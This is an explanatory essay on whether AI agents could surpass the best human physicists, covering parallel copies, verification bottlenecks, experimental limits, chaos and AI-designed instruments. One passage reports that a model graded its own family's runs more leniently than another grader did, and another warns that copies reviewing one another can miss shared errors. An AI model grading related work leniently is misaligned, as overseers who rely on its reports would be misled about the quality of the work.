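A company trains a model once, at great expense, and after that pays only to run each copy, whereas every new human expert has to learn the field from the beginning. Opus 5.5 cost about $11 an hour in the FrontierPhysics tests. The Guardian's figure of $15 million for the Navier–Stokes proof comes to about $17 per agent-hour.

Copying helps most where experts are scarce. Witten thought the Yang–Mills proof needed ten people like Balaban, but there was only one. If a model reaches his level, anyone with enough computers can run ten copies of it the same day. An agent can also be copied halfway through a project. A physicist who has worked on a problem for three months and sees four ways forward has to choose one, while four copies of an agent can start from the same notes and try one each.

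The same website describes hypothetical copies that trade experiences, but current models do this poorly. A model's internal settings normally stay fixed while it works, so what one copy learns reaches the others only if it writes notes and they read them. Sharing gets harder as the number of copies grows. Ten people form 45 pairs, but 10,000 agents form about 50 million, so somebody has to decide which information goes to which agents. *Superintelligence 5* mentions better organisation as well as greater numbers as ways to improve a collective mind, which does best at tasks that split into parallel parts, such as a search for counterexamples. A long derivation doesn't split well because each line depends on the one before.

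### Reading everything

The *Physical Review* journals have published more than half a million papers since 1893. A physicist who read one every working day for 40 years would get through about 10,000, or at most 2% of them. Current models seem to have memorised much of the physics literature, and every copy of a model starts with the same knowledge.

Wide reading can produce discoveries without unusual insight. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of medical papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, to thick blood, while another showed that fish oil makes blood thinner. Hardly anyone had read both. He suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small clinical trial later supported him. Physics probably contains similar gaps between specialities, though nobody knows how many or how important.

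A model can also work with more text at once than a person can hold in memory. A token is about three quarters of a word, so a model that can take in a million tokens at once has room for about 125 papers of 6,000 words each. But it doesn't necessarily use that text well. Some of Astra's failed runs on FrontierPhysics missed the most important papers.

### Twenty attempts at a hard problem

Many attempts can replace one brilliant attempt if each has some chance of success. Suppose an agent solves a problem 5% of the time. The chance that 20 independent attempts all fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one success is about 64%. With 100 attempts, it is more than 99%.

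The calculation fails if the attempts share a blind spot. Suppose that the agent can never solve half of a set of problems, because it always makes the same wrong assumption, and solves the other half 10% of the time. Its average is still 5%, but extra attempts help much less:

| Attempts per problem | Solved, if every attempt has an independent 5% chance | Solved, if half the problems are out of reach |
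|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 20% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

Agents on FrontierPhysics behave more like the last column. Opus 5.5 passed eight of the 56 projects in all three attempts, but it would have done so on only about one if the attempts were independent and every project had the same chance of success. Some projects are harder than others, but whatever the reason, a fourth attempt is unlikely to succeed on a project where three attempts have failed. The Go program KataGo is an extreme case, because ten thousand copies of it would all have lost to the same trick with a ring of stones.

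Using many ideas and agents worked well in Claude's attempt on the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026. Gusev and Bernal Neira recount that the model came up with more than 600 initial ideas and ran about sixty other agents. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it proved that more than 66% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, up from a previous best of about 42%. Hundreds of ideas could fail without harm because mathematicians and then Lean checked the surviving argument.

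### Finding the right answer in the pile

Without such a check, 20 attempts may be no more useful than one. If one answer in 20 is right and nobody can tell which, choosing at random succeeds 5% of the time. Even a fairly accurate check can leave most of the accepted answers wrong. A reviewer who accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones would accept, on average, 0.9 right answers and 1.9 wrong ones from those 20, so only about a third of the accepted answers would be right. If the reviewer accepted only 1% of wrong answers, the share would rise to 83%.

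Choosing the most common answer among the attempts works if the wrong answers all differ, but if the attempts share a mistake, that answer may be wrong.

Copies of a model may also grade one another's work too leniently. You et al. had two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.5, grade the same runs. Among 67 of Opus 5.5's runs with correct numbers, the graders disagreed on nine, and Opus was more lenient on eight of them. On Astra's runs, they disagreed on five, and Opus was more lenient on three. The sample is small, but it suggests that a model is a poor judge of its own family's work.

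People can do the checking instead, but they are slow. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of agents a topic or a field and told them to make progress, but supplied no ideas. Within weeks the agents had written notes, drafts and proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The two researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but estimated that a full review would take them months. They can't yet say how much of the material is new or correct. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) describes the same problem in experimental work, where human checking generally replaced technical work as the slowest step.

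The Navier–Stokes agents wrote about 100 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 3,300 years to read them. OpenAI could ignore nearly all of that text because Lean could check the final proof. A theory of quantum gravity has no equivalent check, so 10,000 agents working on one might mostly produce thousands of competing theories that people would still have to debate.

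### What happened when people added researchers

Chipmakers have already tried adding large numbers of researchers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) define research productivity as the growth rate of some result divided by the number of researchers, a number they estimate from spending and wages. Transistor density doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, but by 2014 keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start, so research productivity had fallen by about 7% a year. Across the American economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

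Progress would have slowed without the extra researchers. At 7% growth a year, the number of researchers takes about 34 years to increase tenfold. A chipmaker that could copy its researchers would have ten times as many overnight, but would then need still more copies to keep up the faster pace.

The result also depends on the measure. Transistor density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, which multiplied it by roughly two million. If Bloom and colleagues had counted transistors added per researcher instead of the growth rate, they would have found an enormous rise in productivity. Physics has no agreed unit of progress, so the figure for chips suggests at most that ten times the effort may not give ten times the progress.

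How much of that warning applies to copies depends on why productivity fell. If people make the easy discoveries first, copies will face the same shortage. If researchers now have to learn more before they can start, copies avoid most of that extra learning, because the model they are copied from only has to be trained once. Duplicated effort could be a bigger problem for copies than for people, since copies with the same instructions tend to try the same things.

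Adding people may also change the kind of work that gets done. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They measured how far each one displaced the work it was based on:

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

For a given paper, a is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its sources, b is the number that cite both the paper and its sources, and c is the number that cite only the sources. A paper that makes its sources obsolete scores close to 1, and one that builds on them without replacing them scores close to −1.

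Two famous physics papers show the difference. The 1987 paper that introduced self-organised criticality had three authors and scored 0.86. Self-organised criticality is the idea that systems such as sandpiles drift towards the edge of collapse by themselves. In 1995, seven authors reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that Einstein had predicted seventy years earlier. Their paper scored −0.58, but the work won a Nobel Prize, so a low score doesn't mean a result is unimportant.

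Papers by teams of 50 scored about 70 percentile points lower on this measure than papers by one person. The researchers found that the same people's papers also scored lower when they worked in larger teams. But large teams may choose different projects, and long reference lists tend to lower the score.

Copies could avoid some of this. A company can run 10,000 agents as 2,000 separate teams of five, with no careers to protect and no senior colleague to persuade. Copies could keep the originality of small teams if it comes from having fewer people to convince, but copies of one model would lose it if it comes from each team having a different background. Giving the teams different instructions, as OpenAI did with its Navier–Stokes groups, can restore some variety. Using several models can also help, though the three that Schwartz used sometimes made the same mistakes.

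### One machine against the whole profession

Groups of people have long been able to do more work than the best individual physicist. In 2015 ATLAS and CMS, two experiments at CERN's particle collider near Geneva, published a joint paper measuring the Higgs boson's mass, with more than 5,000 authors. Einstein could not have built either detector alone. If machines surpass the best physicist only by working in large numbers, they will do what large collaborations already do, but more cheaply and without years of hiring and training.

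Machines could do more hours of work than all research physicists combined. If the world has 100,000 research physicists who each work 2,000 hours a year, they work 200 million hours in total. Ten thousand agents running all year at ten times human speed would do the equivalent of 876 million hours of human work. At $11 to $17 per agent-hour, they would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, roughly what CERN spends. But this comparison treats every hour as equally useful, and the best agents still fail at most whole projects.

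Particle physicists would have work for many AI agents. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026), a paper based on ATLAS data, describes human time as the scarcest resource in data analysis. It predicts that experiments will become much more productive if agents can follow up every possible improvement. As of August 2026, however, it judged AI systems still slightly worse than a competent researcher at extracting physics from data.

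Physicists are also more varied than copies of one model. They trained in different places, under different supervisors, and many would be pleased to find a rival's mistake. Large particle-physics collaborations put each analysis through three or four levels of human review. If copies of one model did both the analysis and the reviews, a mistake that the model always makes could pass every level.

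## What experiment and computation allow

Some limits on physics research come from the work itself and apply to any researcher, human or machine. A better physicist would still have to wait for a detector, and a larger group might only produce more theories that nobody can test. Where these limits are tight, even a far more able machine could not go much beyond the human peak.

### The part that can't be hurried

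The part of a project that can't be sped up limits the speed of the whole. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer who argued in 1967 that extra processors do little for a program if many of its steps have to run one after another. In experimental physics, that part is mostly waiting for apparatus, which people have to build, adjust and run until it has collected enough data. If waiting takes 30% of a project, infinitely fast thought would make the whole project 3.3 times as fast. Thinking ten times as fast as a person already makes it 2.7 times as fast, so further speed adds little.

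But the waiting time can be shortened. If better planning halved it, the cap would rise from 3.3 to 6.7. Better instruments also shorten the waiting. The random error in an average of N measurements shrinks as 1/√N, so a result ten times as precise needs a hundred times as much data. A physicist who halves the noise in each measurement needs only a quarter as many for the same precision.

Amdahl's law also applies to each project separately. A machine waiting for one experiment can work on a thousand others, if there is apparatus for them. Each result still takes as long, but many more arrive each year.

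### One eclipse and two very large machines

Einstein needed few new data for general relativity. He started from the conflict between Newton's theory, in which gravity acts instantly at any distance, and special relativity, in which nothing can travel faster than light. He also knew that all objects fall at the same rate, and he could check his theory against the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) calls the Mercury result a postdiction, because astronomers already knew the answer. The bending of starlight by twice the Newtonian estimate was a real prediction.

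Einstein had his first idea for general relativity in 1907, finished the equations in 1915, and waited until 1919 for an eclipse to test them. If he had done the theoretical work instantly, the process would have taken four years instead of twelve, all of them spent waiting for the eclipse.

The Higgs boson and gravitational waves took much longer to find because nobody could observe them without an enormous machine. Peter Higgs predicted his particle in 1964, but CERN didn't approve the Large Hadron Collider, the machine that found it, until 1994. Construction of LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, also began in 1994. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, LIGO took more than 20 years to detect its first wave, including a four-year shutdown for improvements. Each detector has two arms four kilometres long, and a passing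 wave changes their length by less than the width of a proton.

| Discovery | Predicted | Observed | Years from starting the decisive machine to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs boson | 1964 | 2012 | 18 of 48 |
| Gravitational waves | 1916 | 2015 | 21 of 99 |

If everything before the start of each machine had taken no time, physicists would have found the Higgs boson 2.7 times as fast and detected gravitational waves 4.7 times as fast. These figures overstate how much time faster thinking could have saved, because both machines relied on earlier technology, such as superconducting magnets and stable lasers, that people had to develop through experiments.

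Still, much of the delay came from slow thinking. In 1916 Einstein predicted gravitational waves and described the process that makes lasers possible, but nobody built a laser until 1960. In 1936 he came to doubt that gravitational waves existed, and physicists argued about it for another twenty years. Politics also caused delay. The United States had begun building a more powerful collider than CERN's, but Congress cancelled it in 1993 to save money. So the delays on record may be far longer than the time physicists needed to get their apparatus.

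### A factor of 10^15

For quantum gravity, the apparatus may never exist. Physicists expect quantum effects in gravity to become strong near the Planck energy, which they get by combining the constants of quantum theory (ħ), relativity (c) and gravity (G):

E_P = √(ħc⁵/G) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 GeV

One GeV is roughly the energy in the mass of a proton at rest. The Large Hadron Collider reaches 13,600 GeV, which is short of the Planck energy by a factor of about 10^15. With the same magnets, a ring's energy grows in proportion to its size, so a collider that reached the Planck energy would be about 2,600 light years around.

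Theories that differ only near that energy predict the same results for every experiment anyone can do. A theoretical physicist writing in Science 2.0 does not count a theory as testable if the test needs an accelerator the size of Earth's orbit. String theory and loop quantum gravity have lacked decisive evidence for decades, and a machine's proposal, such as the one Chandrasekaran developed with Astra, also starts without it.

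Clever indirect tests can sometimes replace the accelerator. Some proposals for quantum gravity imply that light with energy E travels more slowly than low-energy light by a fraction of about E/E_P. In 2009 the Fermi space telescope recorded a burst of gamma rays that had travelled for about 7 billion years. Its most energetic photon carried about 31 GeV, so the fraction would be 2.5 × 10^−18, which over that distance should have delayed the photon by about a second. The photon arrived less than 0.9 seconds after the burst began, which counts against the simplest proposals of this kind but not against theories that predict no delay.

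There may be other indirect tests that nobody has thought of yet, and a better physicist could help most by finding them. Science 2.0 suggests using AI to check each new theory for consistency, compare it with existing data, and work out which observations would distinguish it from competing theories. A machine that searched thousands of possible observations might find one that people had missed. It might also find that none is practical, in which case greater intelligence wouldn't help until somebody built a better instrument.

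### How much can existing data reveal?

Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently intelligent machine would need very little data. In his story *That Alien Message* (2008), a civilisation of very clever humans works out the physics of another universe from a few images encoded in changes in the stars. He adds that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

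His reasoning rests on counting information. Each answer to a well-chosen yes-or-no question can halve the number of remaining hypotheses, so 30 answers can be enough to identify one hypothesis among about a billion. A single colour image contains millions of bits, while the basic equations of physics fit on a page. On this view, scientists waste most of the evidence they already have.

But most bits in a picture of an apple concern its colour and the lighting. The frames also can't distinguish Einstein's theory from Newton's. At the Earth's surface, relativistic corrections are less than one part in a billion, so a camera that measured the fall to one part in a thousand would have to be over a million times more precise to detect them. The blogger titotal objected in 2023 that much simpler rules fit such frames, so a machine would have no reason to consider general relativity at all. Yudkowsky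 can answer that he only claimed the theory would be on the list of hypotheses. That claim is much weaker than it first appears, because a list of every theory that fits three frames would be enormous.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defends nearly the opposite position in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He asks how much extra intelligence helps when other things are scarce. In particle physics, for example, he says theorists have plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He isn't sure that superintelligent theorists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a larger accelerator built sooner. He also expects intelligence to find ways around such bottlenecks over time, so they would delay progress more than permanently limit it.

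The rule for updating beliefs, Bayes' theorem, makes the disagreement clearer:

odds of A over B after the data = odds before × P(data if A is true) / P(data if B is true)

If A and B give the same probability to everything anyone has measured, the ratio of those probabilities is 1 and the data don't change the odds. A better mind can then think of a theory C that nobody had considered, find an overlooked measurement for which A and B make different predictions, or judge the starting odds better, for instance by preferring simpler theories. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for thinking of new theories. Amodei's applies once there are no overlooked measurements left to find and the starting odds can't be judged any better.

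General relativity is good evidence that the odds physicists give a theory before a new test can be a useful guide to whether it is right. Einstein trusted his theory before the eclipse because it explained several old facts with few assumptions. But the same preference for elegance led many physicists to expect that the Large Hadron Collider would find supersymmetry, a family of heavier partners for the known particles. It had found none by 2025. An AI with better judgement about simplicity might have avoided that mistake. We don't know, because experiments have settled few predictions of this kind.

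Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks the history of relativity counts against machines. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports his argument that AI learns by correcting errors, while Einstein faced almost no errors in the existing theory. Newton's theory worked everywhere except Mercury, and astronomers had blamed that discrepancy on a hidden planet, Vulcan. Zahavy thinks a machine trained to reduce errors would also have added a planet.

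Adding a planet was a reasonable guess, though. Urbain Le Verrier, who proposed a hidden planet to explain Mercury's motion, had correctly predicted Neptune from similar discrepancies in the orbit of Uranus. And Einstein did have an error to correct, since gravity acts instantly in Newton's theory, which contradicts special relativity. A machine could look for contradictions between theories without any new data. Zahavy concedes that a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, so the dispute is about whether it could come up with those assumptions.

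Machines have extracted some physical laws from existing data. Quanta Magazine describes how Rose Yu and her colleagues trained a model on data from the Large Hadron Collider and recovered Lorentz symmetry, which is central to special relativity, without building any physics into the model. Kyle Cranmer's team found a formula for the density of clumps of dark matter that fits better than the one people had written, though Cranmer says the formula lacks a story about where it comes from. Both results support the idea that data contain more than people have noticed. But Yu's model needed far more than three frames, and her team already knew to look for symmetries.

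The economist Noah Smith expects machines to go further with this kind of pattern. In Noahpinion's *A conversation with Claude*, he predicts that sparse data will limit AI as it limits people, but suggests that some laws of nature may be too complicated for any human to notice or remember. If he is right, machines would have the most room to surpass people in subjects with plentiful, messy data, such as materials science, and the least in quantum gravity, where data is sparse.

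Rediscovering old results is poor evidence for any of these views. Science 2.0 points out that the observation may have been in a model's training data, or the model's developers may have tried many theories and published the one that matched. A numerical prediction published before the measurement would be much more convincing.

### Chaos

In a chaotic system, tiny errors grow exponentially. If an error starts at δ₀ and multiplies by e (about 2.72) in every characteristic time τ, then after a time t it is

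δ(t) = δ₀ × e^(t/τ)

A forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size Δ, which happens at the time

T = τ × ln(Δ/δ₀)

The forecast horizon T therefore grows only with the logarithm of the precision:

| Measurements finer by a factor of | Extra forecasting time |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 τ |
| 1,000 | 6.9 τ |
| 1 million | 13.8 τ |
| 1 trillion | 27.6 τ |

The motion of the solar system can be predicted very far ahead. The astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated in 1989 that an error of 15 metres in the Earth's present position grows to about 150 metres in 10 million years, but to 150 million kilometres in 100 million years. That is the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so the forecast can no longer be used to locate the Earth on its orbit. Measuring the present position a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by about 30 million years.

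Other systems can be predicted only a short time ahead. If each bounce of a pinball multiplies an error by ten, an uncertainty the size of an atom grows to ten centimetres in nine bounces. Quantum mechanics limits how precisely the ball's position and speed can both be known, so no intelligence could predict many more bounces than that.

Even within these limits, a system can be unpredictable in detail and still have predictable averages, which is why a climate scientist can estimate next July's rainfall without knowing which days will be wet. A machine may also forecast closer to the prediction horizon, or reach it with less computation. In 2023 DeepMind's GraphCast produced ten-day weather forecasts in under a minute on a single chip. They were more accurate on most measures than forecasts from the leading conventional model, which needed hours on a supercomputer.

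Control can also succeed where prediction fails. Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed in 1990 that small, well-timed pushes can hold a chaotic system on a regular path, because the system magnifies the pushes just as it magnifies errors. The controller has to keep measuring and correcting, since errors would grow too large during a long wait between pushes. A machine that reacts a thousand times faster than a person can therefore control systems that change too quickly for any person to control.

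Some calculations are too large even without chaos. An exact description of n interacting quantum spins (tiny magnets that can point up or down) generally takes 2^n numbers. For 50 spins that is about 10^15, and for 300 it exceeds the number of atoms in the visible universe. An ordinary computer can't store that many numbers, however good its program. Physicists instead use approximations that work for many real materials, and quantum computers may handle some of the remaining cases.

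### A question that no program can always answer

A few problems have no general method of solution. Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved in 2015 that one of them is determining whether a material has a spectral gap. A material has one if the difference between its lowest energy and the next lowest stays above zero as the material grows without limit. Whether there is a gap affects how the material behaves at low temperatures, for example whether it conducts electricity.

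The proof uses Alan Turing's discovery that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Cubitt and his colleagues designed imaginary materials, flat grids of particles that interact with their neighbours, whose lowest-energy state encodes a computer program as it runs. Whether the material has a gap depends on whether the program stops. A method that could determine whether each material has a gap could therefore solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

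This affects very little of ordinary physics. The grid has to be infinite, while every real sample is finite, and each particle needs an enormous number of possible states. The theorem also rules out only a single method that works for every material, so physicists can still solve particular ones, as they often have. The mass gap in Yang–Mills theory, for instance, is a question about particular theories, and the theorem gives no reason to think that a proof is impossible. For some of the artificial materials, however, no proof exists either way from the usual axioms, so machines could not find one any more than people could.

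### Are people already near the limit?

A task can leave little room for improvement on human performance either because it is easy or because it is too hard for anyone. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that this is common outside games like chess. They think people already perform near the limit in forecasting and persuasion, where much of the error is unavoidable. They therefore predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

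For forecasting, the usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. If an event really has a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster says 0.7 and can expect a score of

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

Someone who says 60% can expect a score of 0.22. Chance accounts for nearly all of both scores, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the small difference could matter a lot to someone who bets on such events every day.

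The best human forecasters were ahead of language models at the end of 2025. On ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, they scored about 0.081 that October, compared with 0.101 for the best model (lower is better). The institute projected that models would match them around November 2026. Parity would still fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, and only a clear lead over trained teams would refute it. The Good Judgment Project is some evidence against their general view, since it searched among volunteers and found people who forecast much better than the rest. There is no obvious reason to think the best people found so far are at the limit.

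The evidence on persuasion looks worse for their claim. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Giving to charity isn't necessarily against a donor's interests, so these results don't quite refute the specific prediction, but they make it hard to believe that expert persuaders were close to the limit.

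Neither election forecasting nor Go is much like physics. An election depends on millions of people whose opinions nobody can measure exactly, while an electron follows the same laws every time. The unavoidable error in calculating the electron's magnetism is tiny compared with that in an election forecast. Go has no unavoidable error, and people had not reached the limit of skill in it.

### Stranger detectors

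People don't seem to have reached the limit of instrument design either, even for LIGO. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, used a computer search to look for better arrangements of lasers and mirrors. One laser, two detectors and four mirrors or beam splitters allow 3,000 layouts, and ten such elements allow more than 100 million, each with its own distances and settings.

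The researchers simulated a large grid of mirrors and beam splitters with up to several hundred adjustable numbers, instead of trying the layouts one by one. Setting a mirror to let all the light through has the same effect as removing it, so smooth changes to the numbers can turn one layout into another. Their program improved about 1,000 designs in parallel, concentrated on the most promising, and removed parts that had no effect. It used about 1.5 million processor-hours, or 171 years on a single processor.

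The search found about 50 designs that beat Voyager, a planned successor to the present detectors, even after the researchers had optimised Voyager's settings for each type of signal. The best design for supernovae was on average 1.6 times as sensitive. Sensitivity determines how far away a detector can pick up an event, and the volume of space within range grows with the cube of that distance, so the expected number of detections rises about 3.8 times. For the aftermath of neutron-star collisions, sensitivity improved by an average factor of 4.1, which could mean almost 69 times as many detections.

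All these gains are in simulation, and the main comparison leaves out noise from heat, which the researchers treat separately. Rana Adhikari gave Quanta Magazine a more modest estimate for one feature of the program's designs, an extra three-kilometre ring in which light circulates before it reaches the detector. He thinks it would have made LIGO 10% to 15% more sensitive from the start, which by the same cube rule means a third to a half more detections. His team took months to understand the design, which apparently used theoretical ideas that Russian physicists had published decades ago but nobody had tried in an experiment.

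Thousands of people had thought about LIGO for 40 years, as the physicist Aephraim Steinberg points out, so a program beating their design is strong evidence that the human peak can be surpassed. Like a Go program, it could search with little effort because a simulator scored each design, and it didn't have to understand gravity to find a better one.

At least one machine design has worked in the laboratory. Mario Krenn's group used similar software to look for a way to entangle two particles that have never met, and it produced a simpler arrangement than the one physicists had used since 1993. Krenn first assumed the design was wrong, but a team in Nanjing built it in 2024 and it worked. Language models now do some of this design work too. *Meta-design* (Gragera Garcés, 2026) describes one that writes blueprints for whole families of quantum-optics experiments, including some that produce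 previously unknown results.

### Quieter mirrors

Machines can also improve existing apparatus. LIGO has to keep its mirrors aligned while the ground shakes and the laser light pushes on them. A control system measures each mirror's angle and corrects it, but the sensors are noisy, so the corrections shake the mirrors slightly and can hide faint signals. Correcting less reduces this noise but risks losing control of the mirror. *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping* (Buchli, Tracey and colleagues, 2025) reports that progress with the usual methods had stalled.

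The team trained a neural network controller on a simulation of the mirrors. The training scored it between 0 and 1 on each of several goals, such as holding the mirror steady and adding little noise at the frequencies that matter, and multiplied the scores together. A controller that scored 0.9 on two goals and 0.1 on a third would get only 0.081, so it couldn't make up for failing one goal by doing well on the others.

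On the real detector in Louisiana, the network reduced the control noise between 10 and 30 hertz by a factor of more than 30, and by up to 100 at some frequencies, bringing it below the noise that quantum mechanics makes unavoidable in the present detector. The network controlled only one of many loops and other sources of noise remained, so LIGO as a whole didn't become 30 times more sensitive. The tests in 2024 were also short. Those in April and August totaled well over an hour, and the main comparison with the standard controller, from December, covers a stretch of more than ten minutes.

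### Running the laboratory

Experimenters also lose time when equipment breaks down or drifts. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a program to restore a laser that had lost its exact frequency. The company, which builds quantum computers, used to need a specialist for this, sometimes in the middle of the night. In tests with seven types of fault, the program succeeded in 695 of 700 trials. It took 1 to 14 seconds, compared with 5 to 10 minutes for an expert.

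Claude also tuned the laser's twelve linked settings over about 12,500 trials. On an independent instrument, the result was as good as an expert's tuning across most of the range and far better near one frequency, where the expert had left a source of noise that his usual instruments don't display. Claude then tuned the laser for a second wavelength overnight, a job that used to take weeks. QuEra, which has an interest in presenting the work favorably, reports that a human expert more than once stopped Claude from pursuing ideas that looked right but were wrong.

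Logan Wright at Yale designs experiments in which a computer controls every input and records every output, so that an AI system can run them. In one, Claude chooses the shapes of laser pulses that hit a rubidium atom and collects the data. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that Claude can do a week's human work in a night. If a working week is 40 hours and a night is 10, that is a fourfold speed-up in working hours, much less than in pure calculation. The claim comes with no published comparison of the quality of the results.

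Such laboratories suit small experiments with electronic controls. An agent can't yet dig the tunnel for a new collider, and even an AI that ran every instrument perfectly would need people or robots to build the next one. Wright expects that AI will fairly soon design an experiment that people can't understand. Physicists would then have to decide whether to spend years building the apparatus on the AI's advice.
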